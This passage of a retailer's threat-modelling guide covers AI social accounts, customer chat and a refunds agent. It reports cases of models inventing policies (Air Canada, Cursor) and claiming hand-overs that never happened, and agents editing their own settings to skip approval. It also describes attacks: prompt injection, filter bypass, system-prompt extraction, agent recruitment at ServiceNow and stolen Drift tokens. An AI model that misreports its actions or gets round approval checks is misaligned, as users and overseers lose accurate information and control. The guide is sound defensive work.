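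- European Union: the European Commission opened an investigation in January, and Vergnolle described it as unresolved on 3 December. A ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect on 2 December.
- France: police searched X's Paris office in February in an investigation that covers Grok's sexualised images and Holocaust denial, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) says that investigating judges took charge in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.
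- United States: Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, as well as a court order and the companies' profits from the alleged conduct.

These cases test the duties of a huge platform and the company that supplies its chatbot, so they are an uncertain guide to what a shop would face. But they show how long the consequences can last. X said in mid-January that it had restricted the account, and almost eleven months later the company was still answering for what the account had published over about two weeks.

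### Attacks and errors outside the model

An attacker may not need to manipulate the model to publish under a shop's name. Staff usually manage an automated account through a dashboard, where they can edit its instructions, queue posts and approve connections to other software. Anyone who steals an employee's login can do the same. With a stolen password or API key for the social media platform itself, an attacker can publish directly, bypassing the model and all its filters.

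The retailer's map should therefore include the dashboard and every key as inputs. A thief could post a link to a false sale and collect customers' card details before anyone noticed. If an account can also spend money, for instance from a linked cryptocurrency wallet, the same login may be enough to empty it. The account needs strong sign-in protection and separate rights, so that a person who only schedules posts cannot change the system prompt or add a payment tool.

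A fraudster can impersonate the shop without access to its account by copying its name and logo and answering complaints before the real account does. Customers who are used to quick automated replies have little reason to find this odd. A stranger can also tell the shop's account that he is its head of customer service. A model can't verify that from a display name, but ordinary software can check the platform's fixed user number against a list of staff accounts. A simpler defence is to give nobody special rights through public replies.

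False information does much more harm when people act on it quickly. Suppose the retailer has recalled an electric heater because it can catch fire. A customer asks the account whether her heater is safe, and the model finds last month's product page and replies that it is. If the account instead announced a recall that never happened, it would alarm customers and damage the manufacturer. During a flood, people might ask whether a branch is open and travel there because the account said it was. If the retailer's shares trade publicly, an invented reply about closing stores could move the price before anyone corrects it.

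These topics are few enough to handle separately. The retailer can have staff write approved statements about recalls, emergencies and company finances, and let the account link to them without adding anything. Some risk remains because the software that spots questions about these topics will miss some, mostly those phrased in unusual ways.

Platforms also set their own rules for automated accounts, and an operator can break them without publishing anything harmful. The rules differ and change, so the threat model should record the date on which someone last read them and the answers to these questions:

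- Must the account carry a label saying that it is automated, or name the person responsible for it?
- May it reply to people who haven't mentioned it?
- Does the platform require approval for replies that a language model writes?
- How many posts may it publish in an hour or a day?
- Must it post through the official API, or may software operate the website like a human user?

A label that meets the platform's rules may not meet legal requirements, which can include a separate duty to disclose that people are dealing with AI. An operator that breaks a platform's rules can lose its account. Suspension is particularly awkward after a bad post, because the operator can no longer use the account to publish a correction.

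### The retailer's threat entries

For each threat, the retailer records the cause, its path through the system, the harm and the first sign staff could look for. That sign matters a good deal for a public account, because without it staff may learn about the problem from a journalist.

| Cause | Path | Harm | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger provokes the account or jokes with it | Thread → model → public reply | The shop appears to endorse an insult or a false claim | A sudden rise in answers to one reply |
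| Staff or a supplier makes a faulty change to the prompt or code | Release → model's input → every later reply | About 200 bad replies in 16 hours | The model's fixed instructions differ from the approved version, or one odd phrase appears in unrelated threads |
| A thief steals a login or key | Dashboard or API → publication | Customers lose money through a false sale | A sign-in from a new device, or a post with no matching model output in the log |
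| Someone asks about a named person | Post or picture → model → public reply | A false accusation leads to harassment and perhaps a lawsuit | A draft contains a private person's name or tags an account outside the conversation |
| The account reads an outdated product page | Page → model → public reply | A customer keeps using a dangerous heater | A draft mentions a recalled product |
| The model invents company news | Question → model → public reply | Investors act on a false statement | A draft mentions closures, sales figures or takeovers |
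| A fraudster copies the shop's identity | Lookalike account → customer | Customers hand over card details | Customers quote replies that the shop never published |
| Another automated account answers every reply | Reply → other account → new mention → reply | Hundreds of pointless posts, with model charges for each | More than five replies to the same account in an hour |
| The account breaks a platform rule | Posting pattern → platform's enforcement | Suspension, with no way to post a correction | A warning from the platform or a run of rejected posts |
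| The model mistakes a joke for a complaint | Public post → ticket → refunds agent | A refund of up to €500 that nobody was owed | A refund request from the posting account with no order number in the original post |

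## Customer chat: false promises, leaked data and misuse

The retailer's website chat, unlike the posting account, can look up orders. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a bad public reply, because only the customer sees each answer.

### Promises the company never made

A model produces a likely answer whether or not its input contains the right one. If a customer asks about a rule that the retrieved pages don't cover, the model will likely give a rule that another company might have. This reads like a correct answer, so the customer has no reason to doubt it.

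In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the answer, which invited people who had already travelled to claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount six days after the chat, but the airline refused. In February 2023, three days after Moffatt e-mailed a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

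Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.

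The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The company made it negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Rivers accepted all five and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, which is C$10 more than the total he used, so the damages look C$10 too low.)

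The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the Provincial Court, but other courts don't have to follow it. Business Law Today notes that it "is not a court decision". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that produced clear terms and records of careful testing might do better.

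PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* claims that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model says, but *Moffatt* is the only ruling it cites. The retailer should therefore take legal advice for each country where it sells, and assume in the meantime that it will have to honour its chatbot's plausible promises. Another court could easily adopt the reasoning in *Moffatt* because it doesn't depend on new technology. Sookman (2024), a Canadian legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and the decision doesn't establish that Air Canada's chatbot was a language model.

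Reasonable reliance should protect companies from some absurd claims. In April 2026, Fast Company recalled a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website who told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar. Someone who has dictated the answer can hardly claim to have been misled by it. Moffatt, by contrast, asked an ordinary question and received a believable answer. Mistakes like that are less embarrassing, but they are likely to cost the retailer more because many customers can honestly make the same claim.

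In April 2025, a language model answering support e-mail for Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, told a user about a policy that did not exist. Users were being logged out when they switched devices, and one of them wrote to support. The model replied under the name "Sam", and its e-mail, quoted by eWeek, presented one device per subscription as "a core security feature". According to Fortune, the news spread quickly among developers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then corrected the answer on Reddit.

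The users really were being logged out, and the model supplied a reason. A support chat is particularly likely to do this when something has just broken, because customers ask for an explanation before anyone has written one. The retailer can reduce the risk by having staff publish a short notice as soon as they know of a fault, even if it only says that they are investigating.

Requiring every answer to link to an approved page would have helped at Cursor, where no page supported the rule, but not in Moffatt's case, because the false answer already linked to the correct policy. A useful check has to compare the answer with the page. For returns periods, prices and delivery charges, the retailer can avoid this comparison by having ordinary software insert the approved wording, so that the model only chooses which passage to show. The model may still choose the wrong passage, but it can't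 invent a 60-day returns period.

Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched insurance in May 2025, through the start-up Armilla, for claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. Before relying on it, the retailer should check whether its policy pays for hundreds of small refunds or only for lawsuits.

### Reliability over repeated conversations

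An operator that wants to show it took reasonable care has to test the same questions repeatedly, since a model's answers vary between runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a consistency measure called pass^k, the chance that a system completes the same task in all *k* trials. If a system completes a task 90% of the time and each trial is independent, its chance of completing it eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

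Testers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass^k from *n* trials, of which *c* succeeded. They count the possible groups of *k* trials and work out what share of those groups contains no failure:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With nine successes in ten trials, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them exclude the failed trial, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. That is well below 43% because ten trials are too few for a steady estimate. A system with a true success rate of 90% would get all ten right about a third of the time, and the estimate would then be 100%.

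The benchmark reports an average over many tasks, and this average can differ a great deal from 0.9^8 even when the overall success rate is 90%. Consider three systems tested on the same ten tasks:

| Success rate on each task | Average for one trial | Average pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on five, 80% on five | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 90% |

If customers asked for each task equally often, all three would fail in about 200 of 2,000 conversations a day. In the last row, all 200 failures concern the same task, which staff can find by testing each task once and then remove from the chat. In the first row, the failures are spread across every task, and each task will pass a single test nine times out of ten. The retailer therefore needs the average to estimate how many customers a fault affects, and pass^k to see whether the failures are concentrated.

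Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part, its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. That model is more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but the retail part still gives a useful picture of a shop's chat. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes it as 115 tasks on a store with 1,000 orders, where seven of the agent's 15 tools can change records.

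Later versions make the customer more realistic. In the telecoms setting of τ²-bench, described by *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair as well as use its own tools. The τ-trait extension varies the simulated customer's behaviour and adds healthcare by phone or video. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese successor, argues that the original is too centred on English, still contains some tasks that nobody can solve, and combines scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are. A supplier that advertises a high score should therefore name the version and explain how it calculated the average.

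The scoring also misses the failure in Moffatt's case. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent succeeds if the final database matches the correct one and its replies contain certain required text. A reply could include all of that text, add a discount that doesn't exist, and still pass, because a false promise changes nothing in the database. The customers in the test are language models, which *Lost in Simulation* describes as unreliable stand-ins for people. The retailer can still use the measure. It should ask its chat each common policy question many times, in customers' own words, and have the person responsible for the policy read the answers.

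### Checking who is asking

A customer chat that can look up orders can show them to the wrong person, because the model cannot verify who is typing. If it asks for a name, order number and postcode, anyone who finds a discarded parcel label may be able to supply all three. That person might also tell a convincing story about a locked account, and the model may help without checking it.

Software outside the model has to check identity before any order record enters the model's input, because the model can't reveal a record it has never received. For customers with accounts, the software can do this by retrieving only the signed-in customer's records. For guest orders, it can send a one-time code to the e-mail address on the order and check the code itself. The model should have no tool that skips this step. Customers who have lost access to the mailbox have to deal with staff.

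A customer's former partner may still know her password and pass the identity check, and revealing her new address could put her in danger. The chat can answer most delivery questions without an address, so the database should send one only when the question requires it.

Faults in the surrounding website can undo these checks. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar in 2025. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes his report at length and lists four weaknesses:

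- The server accepted the browser's copy of the conversation and checked only the latest message, so a visitor could get past the content filter.
- A visitor who did so could make the model reveal its system prompt and its name.
- The chat window displayed the model's output as web code without cleaning it, so an answer could have contained a fraudulent link or a harmful script.
- The server didn't properly validate the identifiers of conversations and messages.

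Donald said that the flaws had not exposed other users' data. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). Donald feared that someone might combine the last two weaknesses to run a script in another customer's chat, but he didn't test this.

Some security specialists thought the report exaggerated. mldangelo, a blogger who works on a tool for testing language models, argued that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities, because Donald had not shown that a visitor could read anyone else's data or take an unauthorised action. He regarded only the unclean web code as a clear security bug, and a minor one. That is a fair assessment of the chatbot as it stood, but a threat model also has to cover future changes to it. The researchers warned that the same flaws could become more serious if Eurostar added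 bookings or account access (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The retailer's chat already has order records, so it resembles the more dangerous version. mldangelo himself notes that harmful code in an answer becomes a real attack if support staff open the transcript and the code runs in their browser. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that flaws in Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, allowed the theft of session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Anyone who steals an employee's cookie may be able to use that employee's account without a password. Lenovo has since fixed the flaws.

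The remedies are standard web engineering practices. The server should keep its own copy of each conversation, tie it to one signed-in customer, and turn the model's output into plain text before a browser displays it. Links should lead only to addresses on an approved list.

Eurostar was also slow to respond to the report. Donald reported the problem in June and got no reply for weeks, until a colleague contacted the company on LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile moved its reporting system to a contractor and at first could find no record of his message. It also suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. The first sign of this kind of flaw may be an e-mail from a stranger, so someone at the retailer has to read the mailbox where such reports arrive, including after a change of supplier.

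### E-mails in the company's name

Attackers can misuse a chatbot feature that sends customers a copy of their chat, as Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti showed at the DEF CON 34 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that De Ceukelaire had earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. In some of these chatbots, a stranger could make the transcript feature send a fraudulent message from the company's own support address to anyone they chose.

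Checking the sender doesn't help here, because the message really does come from the company. It would pass a mail provider's authenticity checks for the same reason. The recipient may never have used the chat, so the chat's satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the problem. If enough recipients report the messages as spam, mail providers may also start blocking the shop's order confirmations.

The retailer's map already showed that a transcript could carry one customer's address and purchases to somebody else. De Ceukelaire's finding adds the danger of what a stranger writes into the transcript. The retailer can deal with both by having software always set the recipient to the confirmed address on the signed-in customer's account. It could also e-mail only a link that requires the customer to sign in, so that no text from the chat appears in the message. Customers who aren't signed in can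 download the transcript from the chat window.

Heaton notes that a chatbot could be misused in this way even if it were immune to prompt injection, because the system doesn't check who requested the action. He recommends asking the supplier how it verifies the requester for each action. The "from" address on an incoming e-mail is no proof, because anyone can forge it. The retailer should ask the same question about smaller features, such as appointment reminders, stock alerts and sharing a basket with a friend, since each may send a stranger's words under the shop's name.

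### Unrelated work and harmful answers

A general-purpose model can do much more than answer customers' questions, and the operator pays for whatever it does. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, describes a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso of the internet company Cloudflare. He got a comics shop's chatbot to write code, and explained how someone could offer such a chatbot's capacity to other users as their own service, at the shop's expense.

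Suppose an average conversation costs the retailer €0.03 in model charges, or €60 a day in total. A program that sent one request a second at the same price would add almost €2,600 a day. A daily spending limit of €200 would cap the loss, but the program would reach it in less than two hours and close the chat to everybody. The retailer therefore also needs limits on how much each visitor and each conversation can use. A customer who asks for help with a birthday poem is a much smaller problem, and the goodwill lost by blocking her would probably outweigh the model charges saved.

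Several famous examples of this misuse are probably fake. Fast Company investigated viral posts in which McDonald's support assistant appeared to debug code. A source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the company believed the images were fraudulent. Chipotle had faced a nearly identical story in March. Its spokesperson called the post "Photoshopped" and said that its assistant neither used generative AI nor could write code. Chipotle's denial is stronger because it came from a named person and included a technical reason.

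The retailer could face the same accusation, and few people will believe its denial unless it can check what the chatbot said. If it stores each conversation on its own server with a reference number, staff can search for the text in a screenshot within minutes. They should do this before responding, since an apology would make a fake look real and a denial would be wrong if the screenshot is genuine.

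Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. In one test, it refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. In another, it described ways for minors to buy alcohol. Reddit users claimed that the model's only safeguard was a simple keyword filter.

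A word filter can block innocent questions that contain a listed word and miss harmful answers that contain none. Alonso remarked that companies focus on the questions but neglect the answers. The retailer should add a second check on whether each draft answer concerns the shop's products, orders or policies. That check will make mistakes too, so staff should review a sample of what it blocks and complaints about what it lets through.

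A model can insult a customer who isn't trying to misuse it. A customer whose parcel is late may swear at the model for ten messages, and a model told to match the customer's tone may swear back. Only the customer sees the insult at first, but she is already angry and may share a screenshot.

### People in distress and failed hand-overs

Customer chats also receive messages that the retailer didn't plan for, some of them from people in distress. Moffatt, for example, was arranging travel after a death. A shop's customer might write that a child has swallowed one of its cleaning products, or that she is in debt and wants to end her life. If the system prompt tells the model to sell products and stay on topic, the model may offer a discount or refuse to discuss the matter. Without that instruction, it may improvise medical advice. Both failures are serious, and either can happen without an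 attacker.

The retailer should have someone with the right training write approved messages for danger to life, poisoning and injury, each with the emergency or crisis number for the customer's country. When software detects such a situation, it should show the message immediately, stop any sales prompts and offer to connect the customer to a person if one is available. The detector will sometimes react to a figure of speech, such as "these shoes are killing me". An unnecessary help message is a small embarrassment, so the retailer should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid missing one real emergency. It should also limit which employees can read the transcripts of these chats.

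Handing the customer to a person can fail without anyone noticing. The model may write "I've passed this to a colleague" without calling the tool that opens a ticket, or the call may fail after the sentence has appeared. The model is likely to end a difficult conversation with this sentence whether or not it is true. Software, rather than the model, should write the confirmation, with a reference number, and show it only after the ticket queue has accepted the ticket.

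The retailer's refunds agent works through that queue, so another language model could answer a customer who asks for a person. Tickets that ask for a person need a separate queue that the refunds agent can't read. The chat should also give the support team's opening hours, since a customer who is promised a reply "shortly" at eleven on a Saturday night may not get one until Monday.

Delays matter most when a deadline is close. If a customer asks to return a coat on day 29 of a 30-day period and her ticket waits for a week, staff may reject the return as late. The software can prevent this by using the date of her first message as the date of the request. It should also attach the conversation to the ticket, so that staff don't ask her to explain everything again or send her back to the chat.

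### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Users were angry at Cursor for its lack of transparency in using the name "Sam", as well as for the false policy. People judge an answer partly by its source, so a customer who believes an employee has checked her account has less reason to question the answer.

In the European Union, disclosure is also a legal duty. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An exception applies where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but an operator would struggle to rely on it for an e-mail signed with a human first name. A company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name can count as a provider, so the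 retailer may be the provider of its chat even though it rents the underlying model.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, changed several of the Act's dates, so the threat model should cite the consolidated text and record when somebody last checked it. It is safest for the retailer to have the notice in place already, since adding one line of text takes almost no effort.

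A notice that the customer is talking to a model should appear in the chat window before the customer types, and in any e-mail the model writes. Ordinary software should add the notice, because a model instructed to include it may leave it out. The window should also show when an employee joins the conversation. Disclosure doesn't excuse a false answer. Both sides in *Moffatt* accepted that no employee had taken part in the chat, and the airline still had to pay.

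### Threat entries for the website chat

| Cause | Path | Harm | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents or misreads a rule | Question → model → answer | A customer relies on a false promise and claims her loss | A customer quotes a rule that staff don't recognise, or an answer gives a returns period other than 30 days |
| Someone poses as a customer | Typed details → order lookup → answer | A stranger learns an address and purchases | One visitor asks about several people's orders, or enters a run of wrong codes |
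| The server confuses two conversations | Wrong identifier → another customer's history → answer | A stranger reads a private chat | The account number changes within one conversation |
| The chat window runs code from an answer | Model → browser of a customer or employee | A thief takes over a signed-in account | An answer contains web code or a link outside the approved list |
| A stranger misuses the transcript feature | Chat → e-mail tool → victim | Fraud from the shop's own address, or a customer's data in the wrong inbox | A transcript goes to an address that is not on the account |
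| A visitor uses the chat for unrelated work | Long or frequent requests → model → visitor | Large bills, or a closed chat when spending reaches its limit | Cost per visitor rises sharply |
| The model gives a dangerous or abusive answer | Question → model → answer → screenshot | Injury, offence or bad publicity | The second check blocks a run of drafts, or a customer complains |
| A customer is in danger or distress | Message → model → sales talk or improvised advice | The customer gets no help or follows bad advice | A message mentions self-harm, poisoning or injury, and no approved message follows |
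| A hand-over fails | Promise of a colleague → missing ticket, or refunds agent | The customer waits and misses a deadline | A transcript promises a person, but no matching ticket is in the staff queue |
| Someone invents a conversation | False screenshot → social media → press | The shop apologises for something that never happened | No stored conversation matches the screenshot |
| The AI notice disappears after a redesign | Website release → chat window or e-mail | Customers feel deceived, and the shop may break the law | A daily test finds no notice, or customers ask whether they are talking to a person |

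## Agents connected to business systems: misuse of their access

The retailer's refunds agent has no chat window, but attackers care about it because of its credentials, the keys and tokens that show other software what a caller may do. They can influence the model to misuse those credentials, or steal them and bypass the model.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a signed-in customer tells the website chat that her €80 lamp arrived broken. At each later step, some piece of software decides whether to go ahead:

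| Step | Credential used | What the software checks | What its log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat opens a ticket | The chat's key | The chat may open tickets | The chat, the ticket number |
| The refunds agent reads the ticket | The agent's queue key | The agent may read the queue | The agent, the ticket number |
| The agent looks up the order | The agent's database key | The agent may read orders | The agent, the order number |
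| The agent calls the refund tool | The agent's payment key | The key is valid and the amount is no more than €500 | The agent, the order number, the amount |
| The agent e-mails the customer | The agent's mailbox key | The agent may send e-mail | The agent, the recipient |

The website checked who the customer was, but that information stayed in the chat session. The payment software never receives it, so it would accept the same call if a stranger had written the ticket.

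The agent here acts with its own rights, through a service account (an account for a program rather than a person). It could instead use the rights of whoever started the task, which would limit what it could do for a junior employee. But if an administrator asked it to sort tickets, text from strangers would reach a model with an administrator's rights.

Logs are also misleading when an agent acts with a user's access rights. Playtech.ro's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție* describes Rehearsal, an agent that the security company Token built to work inside a signed-in user's browser. The server accepted the user's session cookie and could not distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. An investigator might therefore blame an employee for the agent's mistake.

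### Where each step fails

When programs share a service account, each has the combined rights of them all. If the chat system and the refunds agent use one account, the payment software will accept a refund call from the chat system's server, even though nobody gave the chat system a refund tool. If someone steals the account's key, cancelling it would also stop the refunds agent, so staff might hesitate while the thief is still active. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that a thief with an agent's key bypasses the model's safeguards, and that alarms tuned to normal behaviour may not go off.

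The server that runs an agent may have its own credential, which is easy to leave off the inventory. According to Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, one prompt to a public-facing agent on AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for agents, exposed the agent's cloud identity. The researchers then used that identity to explore what else the agent's default role could access.

Permission checks can also go out of date. Suppose the refunds agent starts on Monday, and its software confirms that it may issue refunds and stores the result. On Wednesday, the fraud team notices odd payments and withdraws the permission. If the software still relies on Monday's result, the agent keeps issuing refunds until someone restarts it. An operator that plans to stop an agent by withdrawing its permissions should test whether this works while the agent is running.

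A tool that does more than the task requires gives an attacker more to misuse. The refund tool needs an order number, an amount and a reason. If it also accepts a bank account number, an attacker who files a false ticket can trigger a payment and also choose where the money goes.

Credentials are often too broad. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* relays a case from NordLayer, a company that sells monitoring for AI tools. A programming assistant needed one access token from a configuration file that also held production passwords and a key to the personnel system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. In another of NordLayer's cases, a company's official connector kept an assistant out of internal documents, but an employee found that a separately created token let it in. Limiting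 one connector therefore doesn't protect the data if another credential gives access to it.

The payment log identifies the refunds agent but not the person whose words prompted the refund. The order number helps trace the refund to that person only if the ticket contains it, and a ticket that began as a public post may contain only a name. The logs preserve the link between the person and the refund only if each system records the same request number.

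### Two hypothetical confused deputies

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the confused deputy with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The organisation gives the agent broad access to the finance system, e-mail and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when deploying it. Other agents come to rely on its approvals. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

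An unauthorised request can succeed even when every part of this organisation works correctly. The finance system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but nothing checks whether the party behind the request may, because the finance system receives only the agent's credential. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file for the same reason.

The agencies also write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges through the tool. If the tool runs with the agent's finance key, the attacker can call the finance system directly, even if the model resists every manipulation. If the tool can only return text, the attacker still has to get the agent to act on that text. The analyst should therefore record which tools receive the agent's credentials and which receive only the data for one call.

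In the agencies' hypothetical case of a support-ticket agent, used earlier to illustrate inherited permissions, the organisation gives an outside company's scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker later takes over that component. The attack works without anyone fooling a model, since the deputy is ordinary software that acts on an old permission decision.

The retailer could create the same weakness by adding a tool that books couriers to collect returned goods. The tool needs only an address and a date. If the developers run it in the same process as the refunds agent, where it can read the payment key, whoever controls the courier company's software can issue refunds.

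In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes a common attack sequence that the researcher Johann Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain". Prompt injection leads to a confused deputy, which leads to a tool call that runs automatically. An unsupervised agent always runs its tool calls automatically. Some attacks make this happen even in systems that normally ask for approval, by getting the agent to edit its own settings so that dangerous calls no longer need it. The map should therefore show an agent's settings as something the agent can change, unless software prevents this.

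### ServiceNow: agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can call on one another for help. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had used this feature to access data through a ticket.

According to AppOmni, three default settings made the attack possible. The available models supported discovery, which let one agent find others to do part of its work. The platform also put agents deployed to the same channel in the same team and made each published agent discoverable.

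Costello created a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's, and used it to put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process this one, the agent enlisted a more powerful record-management agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to e-mail data out of the system.

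The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so the access rules never failed in the usual sense. Costello recounted in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* that ServiceNow told him the system was operating "as designed". The company updated its documentation and e-mailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. It did quickly fix BodySnatcher, another flaw AppOmni found, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing their e-mail address.

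ServiceNow's distinction is a defensible way to sort bugs, because BodySnatcher defeated an identity check, while Costello's agents used only rights that the administrator had. But the ordinary user still read a ticket that the access rules should have hidden, and the operator would have to treat that as a data breach. A supplier has little reason to patch behaviour it regards as intended, so the operator itself has to list the threat and change the settings.

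AppOmni demonstrated this on a test system and sells a product that monitors such agents, so the finding shows that the attack is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to involve a person. His article also recommends putting agents in separate teams, which wouldn't prevent the injection but would limit which other agents the compromised one could use. It also mentions a platform setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. The setting is off by default, but when it is on, an analyst who reads only the individual tool settings could wrongly conclude that a person approves each e-mail.

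### A vendor's claim about an unnamed retailer

Rein Security, which sells protection for AI agents, claims to have found a serious weakness in the shopping assistant of a major retailer it has not named. No independent confirmation has appeared. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* gives the company's account. The assistant's product comparison feature could fetch outside websites, which let the researchers feed their own text to the model. A filter on the chat box limited conversations to shopping, but the app's ordinary search field led to the same assistant and had weaker checks.

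The researchers say they used that field to obtain internal instructions and details of the assistant's tools, and finally to run their own code on its server. They also found map keys in the app's traffic, which is a minor problem if the retailer has restricted what the keys can do. Rein reported the flaws on 13 March 2026 and says the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July.

Rein's claim to have run code on the server is the most serious and the hardest for outsiders to assess, because neither the retailer nor the details can be checked. Rein also uses the case to argue that filtering a model's input and output is not enough, which is how it promotes its own product. The weakness in the search field deserves attention even if Rein has exaggerated the rest. An operator can test for it in an afternoon by listing every box, button and link that sends text to the model and trying the same forbidden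 request through each.

### Stolen tokens: the Drift case

Google's security researchers documented a much larger theft that did not require tricking a model. Businesses connect Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without the business's password.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data. The thief then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Support records can contain such secrets because people often paste them into requests for help. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

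Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all Drift tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Salesloft indicated then that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every customer to treat any token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. An operator that relied on Salesloft's earlier statement would have left its other connections open for another eight days.

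Resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented any of this. Larsen and colleagues also found no flaw in Salesforce itself, which accepted valid tokens. The retailer's inventory should therefore list every copy of its credentials that a supplier holds, and who at the retailer can revoke each one. The thief deleted the records of some queries but not the underlying logs, so victims could still find out what had been taken.

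### Add-ons, and what changes after approval

When an operator connects another company's tool to a model, that company, or someone who has broken into its systems, can influence the model through the tool's description and its results. The description usually reaches the model even in sessions that never use the tool.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a calculator plug-in that works normally until a particular prompt triggers it, and then misuses the agent's access rights. A test before approval would probably find nothing wrong. They also consider an attacker who takes over a genuine service, such as the mailbox an agent uses for reports, and sends instructions through a channel the agent already trusts.

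Approval also covers only the version that someone reviewed. LiteLLM is a software library that manages keys for more than 100 model providers. Awesome Agents' *LiteLLM compromised* reports that attackers put a credential-stealing program into two LiteLLM releases in March 2026. The program ran on installation, before any developer used the library, and collected cloud credentials and server keys. A team could have reviewed LiteLLM in February and still lost its keys through an automatic update. Pinning LiteLLM to the reviewed version would have prevented that, but pinning also delays security fixes.

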